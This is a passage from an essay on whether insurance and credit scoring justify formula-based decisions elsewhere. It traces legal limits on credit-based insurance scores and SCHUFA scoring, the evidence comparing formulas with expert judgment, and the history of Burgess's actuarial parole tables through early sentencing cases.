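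Insurers protested that nobody had ever made them explain a correlation. At a Florida hearing in 2009, the actuary Michael Miller argued that no risk factor would survive if insurers had to prove why it worked. Lawmakers mostly wanted a plausible explanation, because who was to blame depended on the explanation. Insurers suggested that careless people both miss payments and neglect their cars. The Arkansas insurance commissioner's explanation was that people with little money have lower deductibles and cannot afford repairs, so they file claims for small damage that richer drivers pay for themselves. On this account, a low credit score predicts claims without showing that someone drives badly.

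The difference doesn't affect actuarial fairness, since a claim costs the insurer the same either way, but it mattered to lawmakers. They were fairly willing to let insurers charge people more for being careless, but much less willing to let them charge people more for being poor. They also objected when a score penalized conduct they admired. One Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents, who had always paid cash, would pay higher premiums because they had no credit history.

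Legislators wrote these judgments into law. Twenty-nine states adopted all or part of a model law under which insurers should make exceptions for events such as serious illness, job loss, divorce and military deployment overseas. People have some choice about divorcing or joining the military, so the legislators were protecting people whose conduct they considered blameless, not only those who had bad luck.

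The legislators who drafted the model law discussed the scores' effect on minorities and decided not to address it. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2007 that more than a quarter of the African Americans in its sample had scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3 percent in the highest. The scores also predicted losses within each racial group, so they might well have passed the test proposed in *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*. In its summary of Kiviat's study, The Society Pages raises the question of who will be protected if people object to algorithms only on behalf of those they consider good.

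Few states banned the scores altogether, because a ban would also have taken discounts away from people with high scores. Lawmakers found it easier to argue that some people did not deserve a surcharge than that others did not deserve a discount. When a ban seemed likely to pass in a 2006 Oregon referendum, insurers spent $5 million campaigning for credit scores. Kiviat reports that the industry could turn voters against bans by arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidize those with bad credit.

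In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of information, including credit scores and web browser history. They drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of data even when she told them that the data predicted claims or defaults. A proponent of the normative argument from precedent therefore cannot assume that people who accept car insurance think data's predictive power is enough to justify using it.

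### When a score counts as a decision

European courts have recently dealt with a different problem. When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, the company responsible for the decision may be unable to explain it. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Those clients generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

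The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. These safeguards include a chance to have a human intervene, to state one's view and to challenge the decision.

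A second case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the firm used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may be more useful. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to an authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

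The law professor Ruth Janal thinks German courts were slow to apply these rulings. In the title of her paper, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026), she accuses them of following a "principle of ineffectiveness". On October 21, 2026, Germany's highest civil court sent four cases against SCHUFA back to a court in Dresden for rehearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

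Commentators disagreed about who had won. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, stressed that SCHUFA must now explain how it weighs each type of data. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, considered the ruling a victory for the data collectors and noted that the right to a fuller explanation depends on whether a company relied decisively on the score. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warned that the rulings set a dangerous course even though SCHUFA was already replacing the disputed scoring model.

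A new German law on scoring took effect on November 20, 2026. The section it replaced had required lenders to use data with demonstrable predictive value and had banned scores based only on addresses, which guarded against redlining by formula. The new section permits some automated decisions based on scores and lists criteria that limit them. Germany's data protection authorities read it narrowly in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), as an exception to the GDPR's ban on such decisions and not a general right to process personal data. They also want companies to consider its listed criteria when a person makes the final decision.

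Legislators have applied the same approach to newer AI models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for their life and health insurance, and it requires testing, documentation and human oversight for them. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Colorado already had rules on how life insurers must govern and test their algorithms, and in 2025 it extended them to car and health insurers.

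### What the precedent covers

This history changes step 1 of the argument from precedent. The law lets insurers and lenders use formulas to make decisions about people, but it restricts which traits the formulas can use and, especially in credit, requires companies to give reasons and correct mistakes. The precedent is therefore for prediction within legal limits. Anyone who uses it to support a formula in a new domain has to say what the limits there will be, or why none are needed.

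A proponent could reply that some of the limits are accidents of history. An insurance company could lawfully use the same pension table that an employer could not, and it would be odd to copy that distinction into sentencing or welfare. This is a fair reason not to copy the rules one by one. But because lawmakers have allowed actuarial methods for some traits, purposes and relationships and not others, the proponent also cannot claim that the method has been accepted in general.

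The history does not support rejecting all formulas either. In most of these disputes, the critics who won got companies to drop a trait, add an exception or give an explanation, and the companies went on predicting. Lawmakers let them continue partly because the predictions worked, so the case for a formula in a new domain also depends on how well it predicts compared with the people who now decide.

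## Do formulas predict better than experts?

Step 3 of the argument from precedent is the claim that formulas forecast at least as well as the officials who now make the decisions. Researchers have been testing this claim since the 1920s, when Burgess compared his parole table with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, and formulas have seldom done worse than the experts. But the tests cover only some kinds of question, and in several, neither the formulas nor the experts predicted well.

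### How a comparison works

To compare an expert with a formula, a researcher gives both the same facts about a set of people, then checks their forecasts against the same recorded outcome. Meehl set out rules for these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to Dawes, Faust and Meehl's *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), the most important are that the expert and the formula use exactly the same data, and that the formula's success does not come from chance patterns in the records used to build it. Researchers usually meet the second rule through validation.

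In an early test, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared an equation's forecasts with those of counselors for the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into the equation, which Sarbin had fitted to an earlier group. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, saw the same two numbers along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and notes from a first interview, and then held their own interview with each student. The equation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The counselors' forecasts had correlations of 0.35 and 0.69. Meehl called this a tie in 1954, but *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction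 Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) described the gap for men as significant. On either reading, the extra material gave the counselors no advantage.

Sarbin's study, like most later ones, broke the rule about identical data, always by giving the expert more information. Grove and Meehl argue that this does not undermine the result when the formula wins or ties, because having more information cannot explain why the expert failed to win. It does matter when the expert wins. In one hospital study, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctor may have combined the facts better or may have had more of them. APACHE-III, a later version of the system, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did.

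### The record since 1954

Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, and the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one. A critic soon showed that a statistical error had produced the exception. Meehl was still cautious. In the extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he points out that nearly all the studies predicted success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested their formulas on the same people whose records they had used to set the weights.

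The evidence had grown a great deal by 2000, when Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analyzed 136 studies of health and human behavior. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Grove and Meehl had already published a count of the same studies, treating a gap like the one between 50 and 60 percent correct as a clear win:

| Result | Studies | Share |
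|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 | 6% |

This widely quoted count is on the high side, since other analyses of the data put the formula's share of clear wins as low as 33 percent. A second review, from 2006, looked at 48 predictions. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that 52 percent of them favored the formula, 38 percent were close and 10 percent favored the clinician.

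Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians predicted better than formulas, but the eight studies in which clinicians did so had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formulas. Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with formulas, so an agency probably could not close the gap by hiring more senior staff.

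Formulas and experts tie in almost half the comparisons. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favor because formulas cost less to run, and a tie does satisfy step 3. But a tie doesn't give an agency a reason to change its method for the sake of accuracy. The agency would have to justify a formula on cost or consistency, and weigh those benefits against any protections the formula would displace.

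A win can also be a win over very little. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of the Pennsylvania parole board, which almost always followed the recommendation of an official who had interviewed the prisoner. The interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and the risk of future crime. Over the next year about a quarter of the parolees failed in some way, and the interviewers' ratings were almost useless as a guide to who would, with no correlation above 0.06. A formula using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. That is clearly better, but squaring 0.22 shows that the formula accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes. (The study could follow only the prisoners whom the board had released.)

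The results were stronger in lending, where the precedent comes from. Loan officers looked at financial information on 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 percent of the time, and a statistical formula was right 82 percent. Financial records evidently predict bankruptcy much better than conviction records predict conduct on parole, so the accuracy of formulas in one domain is a poor guide to their accuracy in another.

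### Why simple formulas do well

Experts often notice the right things but combine them badly. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' nine feature ratings was modestly related to survival.

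Part of the trouble is inconsistency. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, report that when pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61. Random variation of this kind puts a limit on accuracy. Suppose a pathologist's steady opinion, without the variation, would have a correlation of 0.40 with survival. The ratings the pathologist actually gives will have a correlation of about

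0.40 × √0.61 ≈ 0.31

A formula that copied the steady opinion exactly would recover the difference without containing any new medical knowledge.

The weights in a formula matter less than one might expect. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even randomly chosen weights can work well, as long as each trait counts in the right direction. Suppose a parole formula uses two traits, measured on the same scale and correlated at 0.5, and the best possible formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. A score that weights them equally will correlate at 0.98 with the best score. If the best score correlates at 0.30 with rearrest, the equal-weight score will correlate at about 0.295. Weights estimated from a few hundred records can easily lose more accuracy than that, because they partly reflect chance patterns in those records. With plenty of data, fitted weights do predict better,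 and Grove and Meehl found that they outperformed simple sums.

Kahneman and colleagues recommend a "reasoned rule". The designer picks six or eight traits that obviously bear on the outcome, decides whether each counts for or against, and weights them equally. This requires no outcome records, so a reasoned rule is not actuarial in Dawes, Faust and Meehl's sense, although it is just as mechanical. The 136 studies include both kinds of formula, which weakens their support for the argument from precedent a little. Some of the formulas' advantage comes from applying any sensible rule consistently, rather than from the loss tables and repayment histories that distinguish insurance and credit. A welfare office could get that part of the benefit from a short public checklist.

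Consistency is also a problem inside insurance companies. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) excerpts a talk in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes an experiment at an insurer that covered financial firms against fraud. About 50 of its underwriters, who set premiums, each priced the same realistic cases. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit, where noise means unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They measure noise by dividing the difference between two people's answers by the average of the two, so answers of $600 and $1,000 give 50 percent.

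Executives typically expect two professionals assessing the same case to differ by about 10 percent. *How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports an audit of one insurer in which the median difference was 55 percent among underwriters and 43 percent among the adjusters who decide how much to pay on a claim. At 55 percent, if one underwriter sets a premium of $10,000, another sets one of about $17,600. Kahneman and colleagues found average differences of 48 and 60 percent at two financial firms they audited, and employees with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

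These underwriters were using clinical judgment. Insurers price car and home insurance from manuals because they have millions of records, but they still rely on specialists for large and unusual risks. Insurance is a precedent for using formulas where cases are common and similar, and to some extent for using personal judgment where they are not. The audits also measured only how much the underwriters disagreed, since nobody knew the correct premium. The disagreement means that some underwriters were wrong, but it doesn't show that a formula would be more accurate, because a formula can give the same wrong answer every time.

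Many agencies promise that an official can overrule the formula. Dawes and colleagues found that in the few settings where researchers had tried this, people who could adjust a formula's answer did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, researchers asked people which of several baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished highest had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. If this holds more widely, an office where staff can overrule a formula will be less accurate than tests of the formula suggest.

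### When ordinary people do as well

Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program used by US courts, predicted reoffending only slightly better than amateurs recruited online. Each of the 400 participants read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offenses, and guessed who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. A simple formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which has 137.

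However, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) points out three features of the experiment that helped the participants. The descriptions contained little except the most predictive facts, participants learned after every guess whether it was right, and 48 percent of the defendants had been rearrested, so assuming roughly even odds did not hurt their accuracy. A judge works from long reports full of irrelevant detail and may never learn what a defendant did next. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied each of these features.

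Under the original conditions, the researchers got nearly the original result. People were right 64 percent of the time, COMPAS 65 percent and the researchers' own formula 68 percent. The researchers then asked people to predict rearrest for violent crime, which occurred for only 11 percent of defendants. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, while people were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it. People without feedback did worse because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare violent rearrest was.

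The 89 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for violence would also have been right 89 percent of the time, without identifying anyone who was. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. In one set of cases with long descriptions, they took the half of the defendants that each method rated riskiest and counted how many of the reoffenders were in it. Choosing half at random would have identified 50 percent of the reoffenders. People identified 58 percent, an established checklist called the LSI-R identified 74 percent, and the researchers' formula identified 80 percent. The added detail improved the formula's ranking but hardly changed people's.

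These experiments support step 3 for criminal justice, since courts resemble the harder conditions more than the easy ones. But the participants were online workers, and judges might do better or worse. Scientific American reports that the earlier researchers contested the new findings, but that both sides agree neither people nor algorithms come close to perfect prediction.

More data and more complex models do not always help. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected since the child's birth. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only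 about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple formula with four variables. This suggests that a child welfare agency should not expect a long file and a sophisticated model to show how a particular family will fare. The contest included no experts, so it didn't test whether formulas predict better than people.

### What the contest decides in advance

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but finds it unsurprising, because he thinks Meehl's rules for the comparison almost guarantee the result. The question, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, must have a short list of possible answers. Both sides get the same facts, in a form that a machine can read, and the researcher judges each side by its average score over many cases.

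Recht's proof starts by grouping everyone with the same recorded facts. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and police later rearrest 30 of them. Nothing in the files separates the 30 from the other 70, so under the rules everyone in the group must get the same forecast. If the score is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, the best forecast is "no" for all 100, which is right 70 percent of the time. An official who knew that 30 would be rearrested and picked 30 names at random would be right only 58 percent of the time.

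The same holds if the forecast is a probability. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If *q* is the share of the group that is rearrested, the group's average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Forecasting 30 percent for each prisoner scores 0.21. An official who wavers between 10 percent for some and 50 percent for others, without being able to tell them apart, scores 0.25. Other measures can give a different best forecast, but it always depends only on the measure and on the rate in the group. Recht calls this metrical determinism: once people agree on how to score the forecasts, they have also settled which method is best, and a method that counts past cases will come closest to it as long as the future resembles the past.

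An expert could still beat the formula by knowing something that isn't in the file. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A table would still predict that he will go, but anyone who knew about the leg would not. Meehl agreed that clinicians may be good at spotting such exceptions, but he ended his book with the words "always the actuary will have the final word." He argued that a researcher can count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted an exception, and can ignore those claims if the table still does better.

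Recht objects that this last test itself measures averages. He doesn't think such measures are useless, and he credits Meehl with identifying where formulas help and with never wanting to abolish clinicians. But he argues that officials pursue benefits that the score leaves out, and that the person in front of them cares about the effect on their own life rather than the average effect. Forcing more decisions into the form the contest requires also harms staff, who lose their skill if they always defer to a formula and get worn down by entering data. Formulas go out of date too, and medical risk assessments can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years.

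A defender of Meehl has a good answer to the charge that the comparison is set up so that formulas must win. The proof shows that the best possible formula predicts at least as well as a clinician with the same information, but finding that formula requires knowing the outcomes in advance. The formulas in the studies were often crude, like Burgess's count of favorable factors, and researchers had built them from limited records of earlier cases. Most of the clinicians also had information that the formula lacked, so the proof doesn't apply to those studies. Clinicians could therefore have predicted better than the formula in many of the studies, but they did so in only 8 of 136.

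The defender can also ask what should replace the average. An official who sees what is special about each case will be right more often, which will raise the official's average. Without counting successes, nobody can tell such an official from one who is merely confident. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made a related point in 1952 about doctors who said that every patient is unique. If that were so, he argued, a doctor's own experience with earlier patients would be as worthless as the statistician's.

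These replies rebut the claim that experts predict better than the studies show. They don't address Recht's other point, that a forecast may be the wrong thing to score. Someone has to choose which outcome to predict and decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and comparing a formula's accuracy with an expert's doesn't settle either question. Both are easy for an insurer, because it needs only its total to be right, and errors about individual householders can cancel out. If a parole board wrongly keeps one prisoner in and wrongly releases another, the two mistakes don't cancel out, even if the board's average is right.

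The evidence for step 3 is therefore strong only for decisions that officials make often and that depend on an event with few possible outcomes, one of which is later recorded. Examples include parole violation, bankruptcy, survival and college grades. A judge choosing the length of a sentence, or a caseworker working out what help a family needs, has to forecast such events, and a formula may do that part better. But the whole task has no recorded right answer for a study to check. Kahneman and colleagues, who favor formulas, also expect them to be less useful where a decision has several dimensions or depends on negotiation. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, so formulas can draw on more of what a clinician sees. This adds information for forecasting, but it does not reduce an open-ended question to a short list of answers.

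## From insurance tables to parole decisions

The argument from precedent entered criminal justice in 1928, in a parole report that University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess helped write for the state of Illinois. Burgess told the parole board that it could forecast prisoners' behavior after release much as insurers forecast deaths. The board adopted his method within about five years, and researchers later checked its forecasts, so the Illinois records show how much of the insurance practice officials copied along with the tables.

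### Parole before the tables

Under an indeterminate sentence, a judge sets a wide range of years in prison, and a parole board later decides when within that range to release the prisoner. Reformers wanted the punishment to fit the prisoner rather than the crime, so that people who had reformed could go home early. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, notes that 46 of the 48 states had parole laws by 1925.

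In Illinois in the mid-1920s, the supervisor and three assistants who made parole decisions were responsible for more than 7,000 prisoners. They never reached some cases and gave the others two or three minutes each. The files were so jumbled that a researcher could need three days to put one in order.

The problem became public in 1926, when prisoners armed with scissors killed a deputy warden during an escape and police searching his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that the governor, facing calls to abolish parole, appointed a group of independent experts that included Burgess. Meanwhile, the legislature enlarged the parole board to ten people, and the board's chairman said that members now usually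 talked to a prisoner at least three or four times before releasing him.

The experts found signs in many files that a lawyer or a prominent politician had been working on the prisoner's behalf. Such people can influence a fixed table less easily than a board's discretion. That was a good reason, unrelated to insurance, for wanting a table in Illinois.

### How Burgess built his table

The idea of scoring prisoners predates Burgess. In 1923 a professor at the University of Oregon studied men paroled from the Massachusetts Reformatory and concluded that none of the 60 or so facts in the parole board's files would improve its decisions. Hornell Hart, a child welfare researcher in Iowa, replied that the board could halve the number of violations by using the same facts properly. He proposed giving each prisoner a "prognostic score" and using a table to look up how often earlier men with similar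 scores had violated parole, but he did not build the table himself.

Burgess took the records of 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, who had all been released at least two and a half years earlier. He compared how often different groups of men had violated parole, using facts such as the offense, the number of accomplices, the father's nationality, the man's work record and whether the judge and prosecutor had recommended leniency. He then scored each man on 21 factors, giving one point for every factor on which the man belonged to a group with a lower violation rate than average. At Joliet prison, for example, 28.4 percent of all the men had violated parole. Men whom the researchers had classed as farm boys earned a point because their rate was 16.7 percent, while those classed as hobos, with a rate of 70.5 percent, did not.

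Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the result:

| Points | Men | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The groups add up to 1,000 men, not 3,000, and their combined violation rate matches Joliet's, so the table covers only that prison. The groups' violation rates range widely, from 1.5 to 76 percent, but the top and bottom groups together contain only 93 men.

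If the board had kept in prison every man who was more likely than not to violate parole, meaning the 110 with six points or fewer, it would have held 76 men who violated parole and 34 who did not, and released the other 209 violators. That makes 243 mistakes, 15 percent fewer than the 285 it would have made by releasing everybody. Schuessler reports that two researchers calculated the same kind of figure for 22 published prediction tables and found an average reduction of 16 percent.

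Even 15 percent is probably too generous. Burgess tested his points on the same men whose records he had used to assign them, so some of the table's success may have come from chance patterns in those records.

### Actuaries in the prisons

Burgess wrote that his rates should be as useful in parole "as similar rates have proved to be in insurance". He admitted that a prediction could be wrong in any single case, but expected the rates to hold for large numbers by the law of averages. Five years later, in *Underpinning Parole in Illinois*, Gault (1933) announced that the board would base its decisions on "'expectancy' tables after the manner of life-insurance companies".

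The state also borrowed the job title of actuary from insurance. In 1933 the legislature provided for sociologists and actuaries to make predictions about every man the board considered for parole, and Ferris Laune became "Sociologist and Actuary" at Joliet. He and his colleagues wrote a report on each prisoner's chances on parole, and the state expected them to keep improving the tables.

Laune suspected that the files left out what mattered most. With help from Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence for murder, he collected prisoners' hunches about how 150 other inmates would do on parole. By 1950, researchers could check 110 of these cases. The hunches had been slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, but neither was much better than making the same prediction for everyone.

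The tables also went out of date. Illinois's actuaries produced a new one in 1938, and the sociologist Michael Hakeem compared its forecasts with the records of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. The men had violated parole less often than the table predicted, whatever their scores. Lloyd Ohlin, an actuary for the state, found the same problem among 8,013 men released between 1936 and 1944. He developed a way to correct the table every year, using the number of men who violated parole in their first year to estimate how many would do so over five years.

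Insurers have a stronger reason to revise their rates promptly than the Illinois board had to revise its table, because a wrong rate loses them money or customers. When its table overstated the risk, the board lost neither, and the harm fell on any prisoners it held longer as a result.

Few other states followed Illinois. Gault reported in 1933 that New Jersey had adopted prediction and that Minnesota was using it informally, with an error of only two percent. None of the later checks found an error rate nearly that low. Schuessler wrote in 1955 that Illinois was still the only state to compile prediction tables and use them routinely, and Harcourt counts just one other by 1961. *The Operational Use of an Experience Table*, a report on parole selection, acknowledged that decades of research had "found little use in practice" and raised the question of whether researchers should package their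 product differently.

Schuessler attributed the slow spread to politics, law, money and ideology. He also thought the tables had done little to reduce uncertainty about how any one person would behave. He blamed this on the failure to find facts about prisoners that sharply separated those who would violate parole from those who would not, and on social changes that could quickly alter violation rates, rather than on the actuarial method itself.

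Prediction became more common in the 1970s. The United States Parole Commission, which decided on the release of federal prisoners, adopted the Salient Factor Score, which had only seven factors:

- earlier convictions
- earlier terms in prison or jail
- age when first locked up
- whether the offense involved car theft or checks
- earlier parole revocations
- drug history
- employment history

Like Burgess, its designers added up the points without weighting them, because this was easy for officials to do. Harcourt points out that most of the factors concerned the person's criminal record, and that the fixed sentencing guidelines replacing parole in many states also relied mainly on criminal history. Illinois abolished release on parole in the late 1970s.

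### What Burgess's comparison left out

Some of Burgess's factors were opinions, unlike the easily checked traits that insurers prefer. Somebody had to read a man's file and decide whether he was a "hobo", a "gangster", a "mean citizen" or a "ne'er-do-well". The report defined a ne'er-do-well as someone who did not live entirely by crime but seemed "continuously delinquent" and was never law-abiding for long. Using this label to predict misconduct is partly circular, because a man received it only if he had already misbehaved repeatedly. The table combined the factors actuarially, but some of them came from clinical judgment.

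The same label could also mean very different things in different prisons, as the violation rates that Harcourt reproduces show:

| Type of man | Pontiac | Menard | Joliet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobo | 14.3% | 46.8% | 70.5% |
| Recent immigrant | 36.8% | 16.7% | 4.0% |
| Ne'er-do-well | 32.8% | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Drug addict | 4.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| All men | 22.1% | 26.5% | 28.4% |

Hobos were a better parole risk than average at Pontiac but a very bad one at Joliet, and the reverse was true of recent immigrants. Pontiac was a reformatory, so its hobos may have been different sorts of people from Joliet's. Some of the groups may also have been very small, or the researchers may have applied the labels inconsistently. In any case, a table built at one of these prisons could have been wrong for another in the same state. Fair, Isaac later found similar differences between lenders, and at first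 built a separate scorecard for each one.

The parole actuaries followed insurance too closely in their use of race. Life insurers were still using separate mortality tables for Black and white customers. In 1931 Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, published a table for Pontiac in which being Black counted against a prisoner, as did coming from or returning to a Black neighborhood.

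The tables were also poorly suited to indeterminate sentences, under which the board was supposed to find out whether a prisoner had changed. Stevenson and Cox observe that nearly all of Burgess's factors were settled when the man was sentenced. The main exception was his record of punishments in prison. A man who learned a trade and gave up drinking would have scored about the same as if he had done neither. Laune saw the problem and argued that the board should measure prisoners' attitudes, which could change, to find the best time to release them.

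The biggest omission was the consequence of a bad score. An insurer raises the price, but a parole board can keep the person in prison. The board also decided one man's case at a time, so the law of averages that Burgess cited did not protect it as it protects an insurer.

Burgess partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that if a prisoner was as likely as not to violate parole, the board could still release him before his maximum sentence ended, taking "unusual precautions" in supervising him and in choosing where he would live and work. Burgess also suggested that parole officers spend less time on men who would succeed without help. Used this way, a poor score works more like a higher premium, since the man goes free on stricter terms. This would have affected many people, because the largest group in the table, the 287 men with seven to nine points, violated parole 44 percent of the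 time.

But the table did not require the board to respond in this way, and public opinion favored confinement. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), Burgess described the average man as "doubtful, critical, hostile to parole". He defended parole as a way to protect society. Stevenson and Cox note that parole's defenders in this period stressed that an indeterminate sentence could keep dangerous people in prison longer as well as let others out early.

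### Eugenics and the individual prisoner

The method came from insurance, but Stevenson and Cox trace officials' wish to rank prisoners to eugenic criminology, which blamed crime mostly on people with inborn defects and played down their circumstances. Its supporters wanted to separate "normal" offenders, who could reform, from "incorrigibles", whom the state should confine indefinitely. Long confinement would also stop the second group from having children. Hornell Hart's father, a foundation official, had recommended permanent colonies for "feeble-minded" prisoners for this reason.

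The evidence is strongest for Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple at Harvard who published a prediction table in 1930. They had followed about 500 men released from the Massachusetts Reformatory and reported that 80 percent had failed, though they counted some noncriminal behavior as failure. They thought many offenders were biologically unable to live by society's rules. Sheldon Glueck wanted a panel of psychiatrists and other experts to decide sentences, with the power to hold dangerous people "if necessary throughout life". The couple also favored sterilizing or imprisoning some delinquent women to prevent "irresponsible breeding".

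The case is weaker for Burgess. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote praised a leading eugenicist. But Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that such views were common among educated Americans at the time, and Burgess was best known for tracing crime to poor and unstable neighborhoods. His table included a man's surroundings as well as his supposed type, and it would have worked the same way whether or not a parole board believed in born criminals.

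Stevenson and Cox call it a "genetic fallacy" to conclude that these origins, including the links to eugenics, discredit today's tools. They accept that a statistical forecast may be no worse than a judge's intuition. But they worry that courts still lock people up for crimes they have not committed, and that the label "high risk" may carry some of the old belief in a criminal type. Their reasoning about origins also applies to the argument from precedent, so a parole table's descent from life insurance is not a reason to use it.

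Harcourt argues that treating offenders as individuals and managing them as groups with known risks went together from the start, whereas many scholars describe a shift from the first to the second during the 20th century. In his account, reformers who wanted to fit punishment to the person expected statistics to reveal the causes of crime and the treatments that worked, and parole boards relied on personal judgment mainly because they lacked the money and staff for anything better. The title of a later article by Sheldon Glueck, *Predictive Devices and the Individualization of Justice*, fits this view because it presents prediction as a way to treat people individually.

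The slow spread of the tables is harder for Harcourt to explain. Burgess's method needed little more than a clerk who could add, and his colleagues thought one competent statistician could compile the figures. Nearly every state could have afforded that in the 1930s, yet most parole boards kept using their own judgment for another forty years.

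## Risk scores in sentencing

Unlike a parole board, which decides when someone leaves prison, a sentencing judge decides whether the person goes there at all and for how long. American courts brought prediction into sentencing gradually, usually by pointing to forecasts officials already made elsewhere. Later defenders of risk scores built on the first two cases, although those cases concerned opinions on dangerousness rather than formulas.

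### From bail to the death penalty

Texas rewrote its death penalty law after the Supreme Court struck down the old one in 1972. Under the new law, jurors who had convicted someone of certain kinds of murder then answered two or three more questions. One was whether there was "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and remain a threat to society. If they answered yes to every question, the sentence was death. Jerry Jurek, who was 22, had killed a ten-year-old girl. The jury at his sentencing hearing heard several witnesses describe his bad reputation and his father testify that he had always worked and helped support the family, and it answered yes.

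In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the argument that nobody can predict a defendant's future violence. Three of them reasoned that judges already forecast conduct when they set bail or choose a sentence, as parole boards do when they release prisoners, so the jury's task in a Texas death penalty case was "basically no different from the task performed countless times each day". They required that jurors hear all the relevant information about the defendant, including anything in his favor.

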